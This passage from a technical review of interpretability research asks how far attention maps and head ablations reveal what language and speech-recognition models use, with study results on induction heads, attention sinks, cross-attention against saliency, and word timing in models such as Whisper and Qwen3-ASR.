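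Suppressing the top token in all heads did change the pictures, by 0.347 on a scale of visual difference where 0 means identical, compared with 0.053 for a random token. The sinks therefore influenced which picture the model produced, but not how well it fitted the prompt. When the researchers suppressed ten or more tokens, the predicted preference score fell more than it did with random tokens. No people judged the images, and automatic scores can miss errors such as a wrong number of objects.

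### Induction heads

Some heads have an attention pattern that suggests a function, and interventions confirm that the model uses the head that way. Induction heads are the best-known example. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" and makes it more likely as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads underlie much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

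Researchers usually test this by head ablation, which removes a head's output, often by setting it to zero. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated every induction head while models predicted artificial sequences of tokens. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing an equal number of other heads had little or no effect, so the damage didn't come simply from the number of heads removed.

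Ablating a head removes everything it does, so ablation can't isolate the effect of its attention pattern. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) addressed this by blocking only the induction pattern in some of the heads. Performance on tasks with a few solved examples fell about as far as it did when the same heads were removed completely. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to these tasks mainly through their induction pattern.

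The effect of removing an attention head depends on what the head copies. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The concept-copying heads handled tasks such as translating single words. A test that scored only the meaning of the output could therefore miss much of the effect of removing the token-copying heads.

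Attention is only part of the mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head in Pythia-70M lowered a score for in-context copying by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The head contributes to copying, but this comparison gives no reason to think it is the main contributor.

Models also form fewer induction heads if they have another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in component that copies whatever followed an earlier match. When tested on repeated random sequences with a length setting of 128 tokens, the rest of the model had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The modified models also copied better. Output gates similarly reduce attention sinks.

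### Why a head attends where it does

Head ablation can show that a head matters, but not why it attends to one token and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a method for this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They first break each hidden state down into features, which are directions that researchers can label by looking at the texts that activate them. One feature might be active on names of aunts and uncles. If the attending token's hidden state is roughly $\sum_m a_m f_m$ and the other token's is roughly $\sum_n b_n g_n$, the attention score before scaling is roughly

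$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\,(f_m W_Q)\cdot(g_n W_K)$$

Here *f* and *g* are feature directions, and *a* and *b* measure how active those features are. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so the largest terms suggest why the head attends to that token.

Kamath and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a text about visiting Aunt Sally. Early in the text, some heads at "Sally" attend to the "Aunt" before it, and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle becomes active on "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key of "Sally" in 3% to 10% of the heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic names for an aunt instead. This edit is much narrower than an ablation, because the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended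 to it.

Heads that fetch relevant information from earlier in a text, without needing to match a repeated word, are often called retrieval heads. Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do a similar job on multiple-choice questions. Their queries match a feature that marks the correct option, and the heads copy that option's letter. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature on the correct option and added it to a wrong one, the model's answer changed accordingly.

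In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. They weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In this case, the attention pattern itself carries information about whether the statement is true.

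The features also explain attention patterns that make no sense from the words alone. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in the same model that, at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", gave 0.87 of its attention to an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had added Zambian features to the hidden state of "a". The later head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell to 0.08.

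A head's behaviour on one task can give a misleading idea of what it does. One head that helps measure the width of a line of text also joins the pieces of long words and of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". The head that selects multiple-choice answers mostly does other things in ordinary text, though these seem to be variations on finding content that the model has marked as relevant. Ablating this head only on multiple-choice questions would correctly show that it matters for them, but would suggest far too narrow a description of what it does.

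The method explains a score, but attention maps show weights, and each weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those other scores, but they don't yet have an automatic way to find the ones that matter.

### Damage, compensation and null results

An edit can put a model into a state it never encountered in training. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, warn that the model may then fail because the state is unusual, not because it needed the head. Researchers can replace a head's output with its average over many texts instead of with zero. This keeps the output closer to normal, although the average may still be unusual for a particular text.

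The vision-language study contains a clear example of such damage. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller model with only weak image sinks, the key edit reduced accuracy from 68% to 61%. But the edit had also created a new sink at layer 2, so the drop is not good evidence that the model needed its original sinks. The new sink received nearly 1,000 times as much attention as it would if attention to the image were spread evenly. When Zhang and colleagues left the first quarter of the layers unedited, accuracy was 65%, about the same as in a second run of the unedited model.

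Removing a head can also make it seem less important than it is, because other heads can take over. If two heads do the same job, removing either may change almost nothing, even though removing both would stop the model from doing it. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of this in the Aunt Sally experiment. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

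An ordinary ablation measures how well the model performs without a head, including any compensation by the rest of the model. Holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed gives a better estimate of what the head contributed before it was removed. Even then, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* warns that the effects of removing several heads don't add up. Removing most heads other than induction heads raised the paper's measure of in-context learning, probably because the damaged model became worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens that it could predict only by using the context.

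A null result on a sink is weak evidence about other positions. Moving weight between two tokens with short, similar value vectors should change very little, whatever the rest of the map means, whereas moving it away from "Sally" changed the answer. The result also doesn't apply to every sink, as the sliding-window experiment and the broadcast sinks in image models show. A null result can also have a cause outside the attention layer, as with the LSTM encoders in Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiments. Applying the same edit to a position that the model is known to use would be more informative. If the output still didn't change, the edit would be too weak to show that the sink is unimportant.

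## Does attention show which parts of the audio a speech model uses?

Attention in a speech recogniser often shows roughly when a speaker said a word. It is a poorer guide to which sounds the model used to recognise the word, and it can't show whether the model recognised the word from its sound or from the surrounding words. Speech is a useful test case because researchers often know when each word occurs and can mask part of a recording to see whether the transcript changes.

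### Cross-attention and saliency maps

Developers use a speech-to-text model's cross-attention to work out when each word was spoken and, in live translation, to decide whether enough audio has arrived. Both uses assume that cross-attention shows which parts of the audio the model relies on. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* by comparing cross-attention with two kinds of saliency map.

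The three models in the study have Conformer encoders. The smallest has 125 million parameters and transcribes English. The other two have 474 million and 878 million parameters, and they transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. Each encoder frame covers 40 milliseconds of audio.

The first saliency map measures how much each output token depends on each part of the spectrogram. A method called SPES groups spectrogram cells with similar energy and sets each group to zero with a probability of 0.5. It then measures how far the model's probabilities for the token move:

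$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X)\,\|\,P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \tilde{X})\big)$$

where $X$ is the original spectrogram, $\tilde{X}$ the masked one and $y_{<i}$ the tokens already written. After 20,000 random maskings, the regions whose removal tends to change the probabilities have high scores. Cross-attention has no frequency axis, so Papi and colleagues kept only the highest score within each 40-millisecond step.

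The second map applies the same idea to the encoder's output, setting each frame to zero with probability 0.7. Cross-attention takes these same frames as input, so processing inside the encoder can't cause differences between this map and the cross-attention map.

In the smallest model, the correlation between a single head's attention and the input saliency map ranged from −0.02 to 0.52. Averaging the eight heads of a layer gave a correlation of 0.11 in the first decoder layer and 0.59 in the sixth and last. The last layer's average correlated better than any single head, so the heads seem to capture partly different information. The table gives the correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers.

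| Task | Parameters | Input saliency | Encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | 125 million | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English transcription | 474 million | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| English transcription | 878 million | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Italian transcription | 474 million | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Italian transcription | 878 million | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| English to Italian | 474 million | 0.549 | 0.659 |
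| English to Italian | 878 million | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Italian to English | 474 million | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian to English | 878 million | 0.492 | 0.633 |

Papi and colleagues summarise this by saying that cross-attention captures about 50% of the input's relevance and, at best, 52% to 75% of the saliency of the encoder's output. These percentages are the correlations in the table, not shares. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one map that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, which is 24% to 40% for the input and 27% to 57% for the encoder's output. Even these shares measure only how well two maps agree, so "half explanation" is a fair description of moderate agreement but doesn't mean that attention reveals half of the model's reasoning.

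They also ran a deletion test on the smallest model. They removed the highest-ranked parts of the audio in steps of 5% and scored how quickly the transcript deteriorated, on a scale with a maximum of about 100. Cross-attention scored 41.2, the saliency map reduced to one value per time step scored 52.9, and the full saliency map scored 91.3. Attention therefore ranks moments in time less well than saliency does, but most of the gap between attention and the full map comes from frequency. The saliency was concentrated in narrow frequency bands, typically below 2,000 Hz, and attention maps can't distinguish between frequencies. They give no score for randomly chosen frames, so it is hard to say how far 41.2 is above chance.

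### What the comparison leaves uncertain

Papi and colleagues normalised the attention weights before comparing them, to reduce the influence of possible sinks at the first and last positions. For each frame, they subtracted the mean weight across output tokens and divided by the standard deviation. If three output tokens give one frame weights of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48, and give another frame 0.02, 0.04 and 0.00, both frames have the values 0, 1.22 and −1.22 after normalisation. This removes the large constant weight that makes the first frame look like a sink. Normalising is sensible if the aim is to find which frame matters for which word, but the correlations then describe the normalised weights, and the raw weights may be less informative. Papi and colleagues don't report the correlations without this step or say how strong the sinks were.

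Saliency maps are also only estimates of which parts of the audio the model uses. When the researchers reduced the spectrogram map by averaging instead of taking the highest value, its correlation with attention on a development set fell from 0.572 to 0.459, although neither the model nor its attention had changed. Setting parts of a spectrogram to zero also produces sounds unlike anything in training, and the model may be reacting partly to that unfamiliarity. The deletion test can't detect this problem because it uses zeros too. The researchers chose SPES because its full maps do very well on deletion, and they call it a "silver" reference because there is no true explanation to compare it with.

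The practical advantage of attention maps is that they take much less time to compute than saliency maps. On one GPU, transcribing or translating the test set and saving the attention took between 2.5 and 6.5 minutes, depending on the model and language. Computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours for the smallest model and six to eight days for the largest.

### What does an encoder frame stand for?

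In all nine rows of the table, attention agrees better with the saliency of the encoder's output than with the saliency of the input. Papi and colleagues attribute the difference, between 0.03 and 0.18, to mixing inside the encoder. By the time the decoder attends to a frame, that frame may contain information from elsewhere in the recording. A large weight on the frame at 3.2 seconds would then not show that the model used the sound at 3.2 seconds. The difference is only a rough measure of mixing, because the two saliency maps are also made by masking different things with different probabilities.

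In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025), Meng, Goldwater and Tang used two methods to measure how far the mixing reaches. In the first, they cut away everything outside a window around a frame and checked how much the encoder's output for that frame changed. In HuBERT, a self-supervised speech encoder, a classifier that reads phonemes from the output made about as many errors with a two-second window as with the whole recording. The output vectors themselves stopped changing much once the window reached four seconds. Meng and colleagues concluded that HuBERT uses about two seconds of sound on either side of a frame, which is about 100 frames in each direction at one frame every 20 milliseconds.

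Their second method needs no cutting. It measures how strongly the output $h_t$ at time *t* responds to a tiny change in the input $x_\tau$ at time τ:

$$s(t,\tau) = \left\|\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_\tau}\right\|_F$$

The double bars with the subscript *F* mean the square root of the sum of the squared partial derivatives. Influence was greatest at the frame's own time and fell quickly on both sides. In HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, the influence of other frames grew until about the seventh of 12 layers and then levelled off.

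How much context a speech model uses also depends on the task. Meng and colleagues trained the same six-layer transformer to track pitch, classify phonemes or classify words. Pitch tracking needed the least context and word classification the most. All three self-supervised encoders used less context than the phoneme model.

An encoder frame therefore mainly represents the sound at its own time, but it also carries some information from the surrounding audio, which may span several words. This fits the moderate correlations in the table and suggests that attention indicates the right region of the audio more reliably than the exact sound. The measurements don't cover Whisper or the Conformers that Papi and colleagues tested. Those models were trained to output words, so their encoders may well combine information over longer stretches of audio than HuBERT's.

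### Finding when a word was spoken

Timing a word only requires the attended frame to be in the right place, whatever else it contains. One or two good heads can be enough, even if most are unreliable.

Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, searched for such heads in Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser in which a language model attends to audio tokens. It has 28 decoder layers of 16 heads, 448 in all. For each word *n* in a set of meetings with known word timings, Kim measured the share $M_{ni}$ of head *i*'s attention to the audio that falls on the word's true time span, at the step where the model starts to write the word. He then looked for the mixture of heads that places the most weight correctly:

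$$\max_{\pi} \sum_n \log \sum_i \pi_i M_{ni}$$

where the mixing weights $\pi_i$ sum to 1. One head, the fifteenth in layer 21, received a mixing weight of 0.91, and only three others received more than 0.001. This makes it the best pointer of the 448. It doesn't show how precise its timings are, because the mixing weight only compares heads with one another.

Kim used the mixture to find the audio between two words, where Qwen3-ASR often leaves out an "uh" or "um". Let $C_{\mathrm{prev}}(t)$ be the attention that falls on frames up to *t* when the model starts the previous word, and $C_{\mathrm{next}}(t)$ the same for the next word. The window is proportional to

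$$w(t) \propto C_{\mathrm{prev}}(t)\,\big(1 - C_{\mathrm{next}}(t)\big)$$

If all the attention for the previous word lies before 2.0 seconds and all the attention for the next word lies after 2.6 seconds, the window is flat between those times and fades out on either side. Kim combined the sound in this window with the decoder's hidden states to decide whether a filler was missing. On recordings of meetings, the share of fillers that appeared in the output rose from 6.6% to 74.0%, and about 93% of the inserted and original fillers were correct. The method works well, but much of its evidence comes from the hidden states, so the result supports the timing head only indirectly.

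*NPUsper* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of attention instead of its exact position. In the last decoder layer of Whisper, attention from content words peaked clearly within the spoken word, while attention from a punctuation mark was diffuse. The method compares the attention from each content word with the attention from the one before it. It finds the frame that gained the most attention and the frame that lost the most, and treats the new word as hallucinated if the gain is earlier in the recording than the loss. This lets a phone transcribe short pieces of live speech without padding each to 30 seconds, with accuracy comparable to existing systems.

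The rule depends on transcripts following the order of the recording, so it would not work for translation between languages with different word orders. It also tests only whether a word corresponds to some part of the audio. A misheard word would normally pass, because the model attends to the right moment but gets the word wrong.

### Deciding which audio to discard

Attention can also guide compression. If the frames that receive little attention contribute little, a model should be able to drop them. Xu, Sharify and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten versions of Whisper in *Early Attentive Sparsification Accelerates Neural Speech Transcription*. After an early encoder layer, they averaged the attention each frame received over all heads and all attending frames, and kept only the highest-ranked frames. Most of the best settings removed 40% to 60% of the frames within the first few layers.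 Accuracy fell by less than 1%, and transcription ran up to 1.6 times as fast. In the large turbo version, removing 60% of the frames at layer 3 raised the word error rate from 1.67% to 1.98%.

Padding offers a simpler explanation for this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that attention identifies the useful audio. Xu and colleagues tested Whisper on LibriSpeech. Meng and colleagues report that recordings in a similar test set average 7.4 seconds. If Xu and colleagues padded their recordings to Whisper's usual 30 seconds, about three quarters of an average input was silence that the model could lose without missing a word. They varied the layer and the share of frames in their search, but always ranked frames by attention. Dropping the same share of frames at random from the speech alone would be a better test of the ranking.

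Park and colleagues provide better controls in their work on audio language models. Their method, Triage, discards audio tokens before the language model runs. It therefore needs to guess which tokens the language model will attend to. As mentioned earlier, the encoder's own self-attention is a poor guide to this (rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.31 in seven models), and a linear formula applied to each token's encoder output $e_i$ is a good one:

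$$s_i = w \cdot e_i + b$$

where *w* and *b* are fitted once per model, without labels. In the same seven models, its correlation with the language model's attention was between 0.69 and 0.83. The encoder's output thus contains the information about what will attract attention, even though the encoder's attention map doesn't show it.

To test whether the highest-ranked tokens matter, Park and colleagues deleted them from Voxtral's input. Deleting the top 10% raised the word error rate by 53 percentage points more than deleting the same number of other tokens with matching loudness. Deleting tokens with a matching spread over the recording also did much less damage. The model evidently depends on something in the top tokens besides their loudness or position. The result is less clear at higher deletion rates. At 35%, deleting the tokens that were hardest to predict from the preceding ones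 did almost as much harm.

The test supports a claim about the transcript as a whole, but it doesn't show which audio produced a particular word, because the ranking sums attention among the audio tokens themselves, across all layers and heads, before the model has written anything. Attention from the question to the audio is similar even when the questions differ. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, Park and colleagues asked different questions about the same spoken passage and compared the quarter of audio tokens that received the most attention from the end of the prompt. The tokens common to two questions made up 71% of all those selected for either, compared with 14% for random selections. Such similar maps can't explain much about why the model gave a particular answer.

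Low attention also doesn't mean that a model can do without a token. A transcript needs every word, so for transcription Triage divides the recording into equal stretches of time and keeps the highest-scoring token in each, rather than the highest-scoring tokens overall. With half of the tokens left, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had a word error rate of 11.6% on LibriSpeech, compared with 8.3% on the full audio and 36.9% when Park and colleagues kept evenly spaced tokens. Using the encoder's self-attention to choose within each stretch was worse in all eight comparisons they ran, but by a median of only 1.8 points. So even a map that predicts the language model's attention badly can be reasonably good for choosing among neighbouring frames.

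### When one head cancels another

In *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) found a further reason why attention maps of single heads can mislead. They studied SLAM-ASR, which connects a frozen speech encoder to a frozen, ordinary language model and trains only a small network between them. They used Whisper's encoder with Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B or Ministral 3 3B. The language models had learned to attend from text alone, so any head that reads the speech must be reusing a skill from text.

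Fedorchenko and Alumäe first looked at induction heads, described above. In SLAM-ASR, the speech can serve as the first occurrence of a sequence and the transcript as the second, so after the model writes a word, an induction head attends to the sound of the next one. They used random sequences of text tokens to pick the ten strongest induction heads, then stopped those heads from attending to the speech. The table gives word error rates, with ranges over three training runs.

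| Heads blocked | Llama | Gemma | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3–3.6 | 3.8–4.0 | 3.0–3.4 |
| Ten random heads | 3.3–3.6 | 4.0–4.2 | 3.1–3.4 |
| Ten induction heads | 7.1–8.3 | 23.2–53.5 | 3.9–5.5 |

These heads' attention to the speech also peaked on the word being written for 64% to 76% of tokens. For the same number of heads chosen because they gave the most attention to the speech, the figure was 45% to 56%. The amount of attention a head gives to the audio is therefore a poor way to choose which map to look at.

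The misleading maps come from pairs of heads in the same layer. The two heads in each pair share their keys and values but have different queries, and they write what they read in nearly opposite directions. If the second head's output for each value is about −λ times the first's, the pair acts like one head with the weights

$$a^{(1)}_{tj} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{tj}$$

where $a^{(1)}_{tj}$ and $a^{(2)}_{tj}$ are the weights that the two heads give to speech token *j* at step *t*. Suppose that the first head gives 0.5 to the previous word and 0.3 to unrelated speech, the second gives 0.1 and 0.3, and λ is 0.8. The pair's effective weights are 0.42 and 0.06, so 88% of its attention to speech is on the previous word. The first head's own map would put that share at 63%. Averaging the two maps, as people often do to simplify a picture, would put it at 50%, because averaging adds what the model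 subtracts.

In Llama, the share on the previous word rose from 52–57% for the first head alone to 64–67% for the pair. The gain was smaller in Gemma and slight in Ministral. The subtraction is approximate because the two heads' outputs for the same value had cosines of about −0.66 to −0.79 instead of −1.

Blocking tests on single heads can mislead just as badly. When Fedorchenko and Alumäe stopped the first head of the Llama pair from attending to the speech, the word error rate rose to between 45% and 56%. When they blocked both heads, it was only 3.8% to 7.2%. Most of the damage in the first test came from the second head, whose output was no longer being cancelled, so testing the first head alone would wrongly suggest that recognition depends on the speech it attends to. In Gemma, blocking both heads still raised the error rate to between 15% and 39%, so that pair does contribute a good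 deal.

Nobody has checked whether Papi and colleagues' models contain such pairs. Averaging attention across heads improved its agreement with saliency, so cancellation can't be the dominant pattern in those decoders.

### A map that combines heads selectively

If some heads are better guides than others, a method could weight them accordingly. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, do this with a method called LEAF-X. For each output token, it gives every head a weight based on the entropy *H* of its attention over the *T* audio frames:

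$$w = \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where τ controls how strongly the method favours focused heads. With τ = 1, a head that attends to a single frame gets a weight of 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly gets 0. A head that divides its attention evenly among 10 of 1,500 frames gets 0.69. LEAF-X then combines the layers by a form of attention rollout. Two optional steps multiply each attention weight by the size of its gradient, and favour the layers whose removal most reduces the token's probability.

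Entropy alone can't distinguish a head that attends to the right word from one that contributes almost nothing to the output. A head with all its attention on one sink frame has an entropy of 0, so the method gives it the highest possible weight. The gradient step should correct for this, because the gradient for an attention weight is small when the sink's value vector has a small norm. The method also can't represent heads that cancel each other out, since it only adds maps together and ignores the sign of the gradient.

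Ranjan and colleagues tested Whisper on LibriSpeech. The deletion score reflects how quickly the model loses confidence as they mask the highest-ranked audio. Infidelity is the gap between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change after a random disturbance. Lower is better for both. Overlap compares the highest-ranked frames with the word's true time span, and higher is better. SaCo is another method that combines attention with gradients.

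| Method | Deletion | Infidelity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cross-attention | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| SaCo | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| LEAF-X without entropy weights | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| LEAF-X without gradients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

LEAF-X did better than raw attention on all three measures, and results were similar for Canary-Qwen, which feeds speech into a language model. Entropy weighting made the largest difference, so sinks apparently don't dominate the result, at least with the other steps in place. Ranjan and colleagues rescaled all the scores, so 0.45 has no direct meaning, and they estimate that deletion and infidelity vary by 0.03 to 0.07 between runs. LEAF-X's lead over raw attention on deletion is about two to four times that variation, but its lead over SaCo is at most about twice as large as the variation.

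The deletion and infidelity scores assess faithfulness, while overlap with the spoken word assesses timing. A method can do better on timing but worse on faithfulness, as SaCo did when it located words at least as well as LEAF-X but had worse deletion and infidelity scores. LEAF-X converts each encoder frame to a time in the recording by its position alone, so its maps cannot show any mixing inside the encoder. Ranjan and colleagues describe LEAF-X as a tool to support audits, not as proof of what caused a transcript.

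### Where a word is and why the model wrote it

A speech recogniser can attend to the right moment in the audio and still output a word for another reason. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) created 700 synthetic recordings for *Beyond Transcription* in which an unlikely word replaces a similar-sounding, more likely one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper transcribed the more likely word in 153 cases. A cross-attention map for "rice" could highlight the moment when the speaker said "lice", but it would look much the same if the speaker had said "rice".

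Glazer and colleagues replaced parts of Whisper's internal state with values from a recording of white noise and found that the bias arises in the encoder. The frame that the decoder attends to may therefore already favour "rice". This differs from the common assumption that the encoder represents the sound and the decoder, which works like a language model, supplies the expectations. The decoder still matters, because Qwen2-Audio uses the same frozen encoder with a larger language model and made this kind of error in 251 cases, and the encoder can't account for all of them.

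Kim studied the opposite case, in which a model detects a filler but leaves it out of the transcript. He gave Qwen3-ASR the true transcript up to each of 559 places where the speaker said "uh" or "um", and checked what it predicted next. The filler was among the model's five most likely tokens at 77% of them. Kim then applied the output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, at the 490 places where another word followed the filler. In layers 17 to 19, the filler ranked above the next word at most of these places, but by layer 23 it did so at only 19%. The timing head can show where the "um" is. To find out why the transcript omits it, Kim had to compare how the filler and the next word ranked in the upper layers, which no attention map records.
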